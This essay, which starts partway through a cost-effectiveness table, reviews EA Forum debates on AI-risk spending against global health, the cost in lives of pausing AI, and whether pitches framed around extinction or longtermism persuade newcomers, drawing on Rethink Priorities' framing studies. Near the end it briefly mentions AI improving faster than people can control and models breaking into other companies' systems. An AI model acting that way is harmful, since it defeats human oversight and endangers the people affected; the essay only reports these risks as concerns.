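| Kwa | Under $10 billion cuts risk by 0.1 points | Under $1,250 |
| Lifland, AI | 10% risk; $3 billion removes a hundredth of it | $375 |
| The same, with Nanda's floor | 1% risk | $3,750 |
| The same, with the superforecasters' median | 0.38% risk | $9,900 |
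| Lifland, disease, before adjustment | 3% risk; $250 billion removes a hundredth of it | $104,000 |
| Lifland, disease, after adjustment | A hundred times cheaper | $1,000 |

Linch thought that reducing catastrophic risks was probably a better use of money than global health, even for someone who cares only about people alive now. But he warned that it was only ten to a hundred times better, so new evidence could easily reverse the conclusion. By contrast, someone counting 10²⁰ future people could be wrong by a factor of a million and still reach the same conclusion.

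AI risk work also has stronger competitors than malaria nets. Linch mentioned animal welfare work and campaigning for better foreign aid. Lifland estimated that the best animal charities save the equivalent of one human life for $450, close to his figure for AI. He called the animal charity estimate especially rough because it depends on how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a person's.

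Diminishing returns make the comparison even harder. One commenter expected the world to spend about $100 billion on existential risk over the next century regardless, so a new donor's money would come on top of that. The commenter thought the next $10 billion might reduce the risk by a percentage point, but that later money might reduce it by much less than 0.1 percentage points per $10 billion. Malaria prevention is a better use of money once $10 billion reduces existential risk by less than about 0.03 percentage points.

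Linch replied that nobody understood the field well enough to be confident that returns would fall so far. If there is even a one in ten chance that $10 billion still reduces the risk by a full percentage point, the average reduction is at least 0.1 points, which is enough. Relying on that average is reasonable for a donor who cares only about averages, but it means accepting a 90% chance that the money achieves little.

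These prices apply to donors more than to people choosing careers. Nanda argued that it is hard to turn money into useful AI safety research, so someone who can do the research gives up a lot by earning money to donate instead. He granted that his own donations might do more good in global health. A researcher with unusual skills may therefore have a strong reason to work on AI even if a donor should fund malaria nets.

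The numbers are much more favourable for a government. One commenter on Lifland's post summarised Carl Shulman's argument that reducing the risk by one percentage point would save 3.3 million American lives in expectation. The US government will typically spend over $5 million to save a life, so it should be willing to pay up to $16.5 trillion for that reduction. Even at the pessimistic price of $100 billion for a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, each American life saved would cost about $300,000, without counting lives saved abroad.

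Lifland objected that altruists should compare their options with the best available, not with what the US government will pay. He was right, but Shulman's argument still supports much of what Nanda wanted to say. Societies spend far too little on these risks by their own standards, even if a particular donor could save more lives elsewhere.

Alexander replied that Lifland's comparison left out equally awkward questions, such as whether extinction would be good because it ends all animal suffering. He admitted that his own view rested on a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", beyond the billions of deaths. Lifland thought an honest pitch should acknowledge this. That feeling is a much weaker commitment than strong longtermism. One commenter guessed that putting existential risk first requires valuing future generations at perhaps 10 to 100 times the present one, which is still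 more than a strict person-affecting view allows.

### Pausing AI

Safety research costs money, but a pause in AI development could also lead to more deaths if AI would otherwise have produced new medicines. In a later comment on Nanda's post, Matthew Barnett argued that the post's central claim is therefore false if pausing AI now is one of EA's core actions.

He supposed that AI has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a ten-year pause would optimistically halve it. About 63 million people die each year, rising to 74 million by 2035, so he used an average of 68 million. If AI-enabled medicine would have saved all of them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the people now alive. In expectation, it would save only 1% of the people now alive, about 82 million. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would lead to about 136 million deaths, more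 than it would prevent in expectation.

The calculation depends most on the assumption that AI would prevent every death. If it prevented fewer than 12% of them, the ten-year pause would save more lives than it lost. Existing AI systems could also keep helping medical researchers during a pause, so a pause might not lose all of the gains.

Barnett treats deaths from old age as comparable to deaths in war, assuming that AI medicine would greatly lengthen life. If the medicine instead gave each person it saved only five more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the pause would lose about 3.4 billion years of life and save 3.3 billion.

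Whether a pause is worth it also depends on the starting risk. At Nanda's 10%, halving the risk saves 5% of people, still fewer than would die because of the pause. At his 20%, it saves 10%, which is more than would die. But Barnett thought a pause might barely reduce the risk, or even increase it, in which case a higher starting risk wouldn't justify pausing.

The answer also depends on age. Extinction would kill everyone, while most of those who die during a pause would be old. A 23-year-old loses far less from a ten-year delay than an 80-year-old does, so Barnett's average does not reflect the conflict between the interests of younger and older people.

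Nanda agreed that long pauses look much worse to someone who isn't a longtermist, and "unusually bad" on a person-affecting view that also counts how many people are affected. He conceded that his post can't justify a long pause for a small reduction in risk. But he doubted that many people hold such a view. He thought most people care about their descendants and what they leave behind, and may regard death from old age as natural.

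This defence slightly changes Nanda's argument. He had presented extinction as an emergency for people alive now, but here he appeals to a concern for the future that is much weaker than total utilitarianism's. This fits his claim about "most reasonable moral views", but it means the strict person-affecting view is an exception, at least for long pauses.

His other reply was that most work on AI safety involves no such sacrifice. More research, better testing and monitoring, some regulation, and coordination with China needn't delay medicine by years. He didn't expect governments to pause AI without much stronger evidence of danger, and even then he thought a pause would probably last no more than 6 to 24 months. On Barnett's assumptions, a pause of that length would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points to be worth it.

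Barnett thought public support for caution would weaken if people heard that faster progress might save their elderly relatives and that the risk was only 1–2%. Nanda agreed that survey answers depend heavily on framing. They ended up with similar views on long pauses, but Nanda was much more in favor than Barnett of not actively speeding up AI.

Barnett's reasoning shows how someone could start from premises like Nanda's and end up supporting the push for speed that MacAskill warned about in 2022. It isn't evidence that Nanda's pitch has converted anyone to that view, which MacAskill said was already common in Silicon Valley.

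Barnett noted that Bostrom had recognised the conflict in his essay on astronomical waste, and that the economist Chad Jones had more recently examined it in a paper on the tradeoffs of stopping AI development. Bostrom has since returned to it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His models allow for progress in safety, the quality of people's lives, and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the last. He finds that people alive now should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

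Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,000. Building it would give people a longer expected life than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 96%. Delaying it could still be better than building it immediately. About 0.8% of people would die during each year of delay and miss the longer life, so waiting is worthwhile while safety research is lowering the risk faster than that.

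For many settings of his models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the required level of capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. Giving extra weight to the worst off favours going faster, presumably because the old and the sick have the least time left.

One critic commented on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that people would use the analysis to promote acceleration even though it sets aside almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible morality. His analysis also left out the effect on future generations. It therefore shows what caring only about existing people may imply, and gives Nanda a reason not to rest his case on that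 concern alone.

By the same arithmetic, a shorter delay needs a smaller reduction in risk to be worth it. Suppose that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, that the wait delays life-saving medicine by the same number of days, and that the medicine would have prevented every death. At 68 million deaths a year, 11 to 17 million people would die because of the wait, so it has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.14 to 0.2 percentage points to break even. That is 7–10% of the risk if the risk is 2%, but only about 2% of it if the risk is 10%. Each further wait would also have to reduce the risk enough to break even.

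## Which pitch persuades people?

Whether Nanda's advice about introductions is right depends on how listeners react, which a cost calculation can't show. He drew on his experience of running introductory fellowships, and most of the people who replied to him also drew on their own experience.

### What to teach first

Nanda thinks a speaker can get people to accept only so many strange ideas. If a newcomer will accept only one, Nanda wants it to be the probability of extinction rather than the moral weight of future people. He also thinks the probability is easier to argue about because it is a more objective question, and he doubts that anyone can make an objectively convincing argument in moral philosophy.

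Nanda assumes that some people are open to longtermism, some are open to x-risk, and only some are open to both. Suppose half of a class is open to each idea and the two traits are unrelated. A course that rests the case for x-risk on longtermism can then persuade only a quarter of the class, while a course that argues for x-risk directly can persuade half. He expects the usual introductions to lose people who believe in the danger but distrust a philosophy that implies helping people alive today is practically worthless.

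One commenter who fitted this description was new to the forum and had just finished the eight-week introductory course, where they got stuck on the weeks about longtermism and existential risk. After hours of reading about total utilitarianism and person-affecting views, they found some implications of total utilitarianism disturbing and had begun to question how much to identify with EA. Another commenter, who held person-affecting views, rejected much of longtermism but supported work on pandemics and AI as "disaster mitigation". So the people Nanda worried about exist, but we can't judge how common they are from two sympathetic comments under his own post.

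Mau disagreed with most of this. Mau argued that the budget can grow, because anyone who accepts longtermism has an obvious reason to look into claims about extinction. Unlike most listeners, people who apply for a fellowship also already like ethical reasoning and want to compare causes. And longtermism takes less time to explain. Nanda's minimum case for AI risk runs to over a page, while Mau could put the case for longtermism in a sentence: future people matter as much as present people, and there could be a lot of them.

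That last comparison makes longtermism look better than it should, because a person who accepts the sentence still has to read the page before deciding to work on AI. Longtermism can make the page easier to accept, since a longtermist will act on a probability far below 1%.

Nanda and Mau had also seen people react differently to longtermism. Many of Nanda's fellows found it weird, and he suspected that many self-described longtermists were deferring to what they took to be the EA consensus. Mau remembered fellows easily accepting at least a weak version, and had never met a professional who admitted to deferring on the philosophy, but had often heard people say they were unsure about the empirical claims. The two differed partly because they meant different things by longtermism. Nanda agreed that most people think future people have some worth and that extinction is bad, but he thought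 they were less sure that almost all value lies in the far future.

Mau proposed teaching x-risk first and longtermism second, and Nanda agreed. Nanda suggested that people judge a moral claim partly by whether it leads to anything they can do, and Mau had seen newcomers accept longtermism and then ask whether anyone could act on it.

Another commenter, who had tried a similar pitch, also wanted to introduce longtermism later rather than drop it. One reason was that many people already say an existential catastrophe is likely, so telling them the chance is 1% may not impress them. The commenter's other reason was diminishing returns.

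None of them had tested either order. One commenter found Nanda's pitch slightly less convincing than the usual one, but noted that almost everyone reading the forum was there because the usual pitch had worked on them. Nanda agreed that this makes pitches hard to judge. He thought his own pitch would have worked best on him, but global health had first drawn him in, perhaps because it got past his "weirdness filter" when x-risk did not.

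### Does a ready answer discourage questions?

Caro's objection about cause neutrality was partly about who would join EA. Caro argued that EA had attracted people who like checking their beliefs by presenting itself as a question, and that a pitch that opens with the answer might attract different people.

Nanda replied that a person may change cause either because they discover that another is even better or because they discover that their own is much worse than they thought. He considered ordinary truth-seeking enough for the second discovery, and a course can teach truth-seeking through well-known charity failures such as PlayPumps, the playground roundabouts that were supposed to pump water for villages. He still wanted the movement to keep cause neutrality and teach it later.

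Caro came to agree with Nanda and added arguments that Nanda hadn't made. One organisation could keep searching for better causes while most people worked on reducing the risks they knew about. People who came to EA through x-risk could learn its principles afterwards, as people who came through charity had done. A more action-oriented pitch might also attract more action-oriented people, whom Caro now thought the movement needed.

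Commenters raised the objection again the following year on Zabel (2023), *EA and Longtermism*. Claire Zabel, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that funded the growth of the longtermist community, had argued for recruiting more people through x-risk and fewer through EA or longtermism. One commenter, OllieBase, shared Nanda's worry that an early EA built around effective charities would have been slow to notice AI. Jelle Donders added that people who look for the most important problem will work on x-risk as long as it is the most important, but people recruited for x-risk may not move on when it no longer is.

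Donders is right about this asymmetry, but how much it matters depends on how often the best cause changes, and OllieBase conceded that priorities had not changed much recently. It also matters less for specialists. Another commenter, David Nash, said that more people are interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in x-risk generally, especially senior professionals from those fields. An experienced biologist who joins to prevent pandemics can be very useful without comparing pandemics with AI.

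### "Longtermism" or "existential risk"?

Alexander's complaint in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* was largely about branding. EA funders were putting "long term" in their names, as with the Long-Term Future Fund, and MacAskill was about to publish a book arguing for longtermism. Alexander thought philosophers motivated by longtermism should say so. With everyone else, he preferred to talk about existential risk, which presents an alarming problem without any disputed philosophy. It also gives critics less reason to accuse EA of ignoring people who suffer now. Above all, he wanted people to argue about whether they are likely to die soon rather than whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions on the year 30,000.

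MacAskill doubted that anyone could settle the question by reasoning alone. The best message depends on the audience, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. For example, "we care about future generations" sounds very different from "we care about the unborn". People who know an idea well also forget how it sounded the first time. He wanted to promote both ideas and see which caught on.

MacAskill had some evidence from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had tested messages on educated members of the public. He said they reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. When asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, they put AI last, though he didn't think we could learn much from this. The labels "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". MacAskill also noticed that many people on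 Twitter dismissed AI risk as doomsday cultism or a worry for tech bros. He said Nanda's slogan really means "holy shit, AI risk", since most people in the field think most of the existential risk comes from AI.

A commenter who couldn't find the tests on Rethink Priorities' website read MacAskill's own examples differently, concluding that talk of risk had done better. One of the three best messages used the pandemic to argue for preparing for threats to humanity's long-term future. Another warned that people's children or grandchildren would quite probably face some disaster. Only the third, about ensuring a good future for the children of our children's children, sounded mainly longtermist. But the first message combines risk with the long-term future, and the second is about descendants many listeners will meet, so these examples can't show which idea people responded to.

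Nanda agreed that it is harder to persuade people of AI risk than of longtermism, but argued that anyone who is going to work on AI risk has to accept the arguments for it eventually, so starting with longtermism only adds a step. He also suspected that people had put far more effort into refining messages about longtermism, which would make the comparison unfair. But he allowed that longtermism might still lead people to AI risk, if those who like it start spending time with EA members and hear about AI from them.

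One commenter under Alexander's post, who often talked to newcomers, found that they initially took longtermism more seriously than the idea that AI might kill them. The commenter said this sometimes reverses with further study, because people find that longtermism leads to strange conclusions and that the opinions of AI experts are frightening.

### Rethink Priorities' experiments

Few outsiders could check the tests MacAskill had cited. The Rethink Priorities team explained in its Manifund funding proposal, *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, that over 80% of its projects were private commissions. Organisations would pay to test their own advertisements, but nobody had wanted to pay for a general comparison that would help everyone. The team raised the money for such a comparison and published three pilot studies in November 2024 as *Testing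 Framings of EA and Longtermism*.

For the first, Rethink Priorities showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of eight causes and asked how much they liked a movement that promotes giving resources to each, on a seven-point scale from "dislike a great deal" to "like a great deal". Each cause had a moderate and a more controversial description, and each respondent saw one of the two at random. The moderate description of AI risk was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the controversial one mentioned human extinction.

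People generally preferred the moderate descriptions. The gap was large for factory farming and digital sentience (the welfare of possible conscious AI systems), but there was no gap for climate change or pandemics. Rethink Priorities didn't place AI in either group. The pandemic result is still relevant to Nanda's argument, because the controversial description warned of "the destruction of humanity" and people liked it as much as the moderate one. COVID may have made such warnings sound less alarmist, so people could respond less well to the same words about another danger.

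In the second study, about 2,100 American adults rated EA-related terms, with 690 seeing only the names, 696 only the descriptions, and 710 both. Rethink Priorities described longtermism as treating the long-term future, "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", as a key moral priority. It described existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction in identical words, as a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology.

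Longtermism did badly in all three groups. It was the item people most often chose as their least favourite and least often chose as their favourite. Global catastrophic risk reduction did fairly well throughout, and when shown without a description it came just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". Most of the other names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, presumably because they didn't know what the names meant.

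In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated broad ideas and specific causes, this time with both names and descriptions. AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction came out on top. EA, effective giving and action on climate change were slightly behind, and longtermism was far behind. In a reply to a commenter, Rethink Priorities gave some of the averages and estimated how many people would rate AI safety above each of the others:

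| Item | Average rating out of 7 | People expected to rate AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Since the middle of the scale is 4, the British respondents mildly liked longtermism, but they liked everything else much more. They were least interested in learning about longtermism and most interested in global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. Younger people rated longtermism higher than older people did, though still not highly. This matters for university groups, whose audience is much younger than the general public.

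The results were hard to predict, as MacAskill had warned. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on them, and the traders got four wrong. For instance, they gave a 72% chance that the British would prefer effective giving to AI safety. But they correctly expected Americans to prefer the name "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism".

These studies support Alexander's advice about labels better than Nanda's whole argument. No participant read a case for a 1% chance of extinction, and people can like the sound of AI safety without believing that AI might kill them. Longtermism may also have done poorly partly because its description was abstract, while the alternatives listed concrete dangers. Rethink Priorities warned that other longtermist messages might do better.

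Liking a phrase is also much easier than changing career. A fellowship succeeds if a few people in each group go on to work on the problem, so a message that most people mildly like could recruit fewer people than one that bores most of them but strongly interests a few. Average ratings can't show this difference. Rethink Priorities hoped to show people realistic advertisements in later studies and measure how many wanted to join a mailing list, which would be closer to what Nanda cares about.

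The team's next published tests were of EA slogans. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's central projects, suggested a set of slogans, and those containing "doing good better" consistently did worse in two studies. According to the team's updates on Manifund, the Centre used the team's findings when it revised the landing page of effectivealtruism.org. The team then planned to compare messages about AI with messages about EA in general.

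### How people came to work on the risks

Zabel's evidence about recruitment comes from her own knowledge of the field and mostly favours the older pitch. She was surprised by how many people doing valuable x-risk work had come through EA, with many others coming from the rationalist community, an online movement interested in clear thinking and AI. When she wrote her memo in July 2022, she knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biological risk who had joined because of x-risk alone. She thought this was less true by the time she published the memo in June 2023.

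But Zabel also said that for most of the previous decade, her colleagues had emphasised EA when they talked to outsiders about x-risk. If most potential recruits heard that pitch, most actual recruits will have come through it, even if another pitch would have worked better. To compare the two pitches, we would need to know how many people heard each one and did nothing. Zabel suggested moving a moderate share of recruitment effort to x-risk for a few years, while keeping the EA route strong.

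She described her argument as similar to Nanda's and Alexander's posts. Unlike Nanda, she centred her message on the danger to listeners and their loved ones. She also thought a direct approach would work better than it had ten years earlier because AI had visibly improved, more credible people had made the case for concern, and COVID had shown how badly respected institutions can handle a disaster.

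Vanessa, a commenter who had made reducing AI risk her life's mission, was the kind of person Zabel hoped to reach. She wasn't a longtermist and wasn't sure she counted as an effective altruist. For her own projects, she was willing to recruit talented people who found the mathematics interesting but didn't care about AI risk.

Two other commenters on Zabel's post thought the new pitch might mislead people. JBentham was uneasy about recruiters using arguments that they don't find the most compelling themselves. Arepo pointed out that an organisation might promise to stop you and everyone you love from dying, and then ignore any disaster that would kill only 90% of people. Nanda can answer both objections, because his pitch gives his real reasons and he would be glad for people to prevent disasters that kill billions. The objections are harder to answer for a longtermist organisation that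 borrows his pitch. "Global catastrophic risk" would be a more accurate label for what Nanda cares about, and the public seems to like it at least as much.

Surveys of existing EA members don't show which pitch works either. In *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company AE Studio reported that actively involved members generally found AI and existential risk less promising than global health and animal welfare. A commenter disputed this, citing much larger surveys in which global poverty was only marginally ahead of AI risk, animal welfare was well behind both, and the most engaged members favoured longtermist causes. Years of contact with the movement may have persuaded these members, or the people who weren't persuaded may have left.

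Some organisations have since moved towards AI directly. In March 2025, EA Forum users were discussing an announcement that 80,000 Hours was shifting its strategy to focus more on AGI. But an organisation can change its priorities without changing its mind about which arguments persuade people.

The largest recent appeal from inside the industry used neither longtermism nor extinction. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They warned that companies may soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that work. The statement refers to "society at large" and does not mention future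 generations. Nanda signed it and commented that it was "obviously good" to have the option of slowing down.

The statement follows Nanda's advice to use few premises more fully than his own pitch does, since people could sign it without accepting any particular probability of extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thought that this vagueness was deliberate and had helped to attract so many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger and that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' systems, when some signatories meant machines that might replace humanity. A government that pictures only the first danger may agree to the request without preparing for the second.
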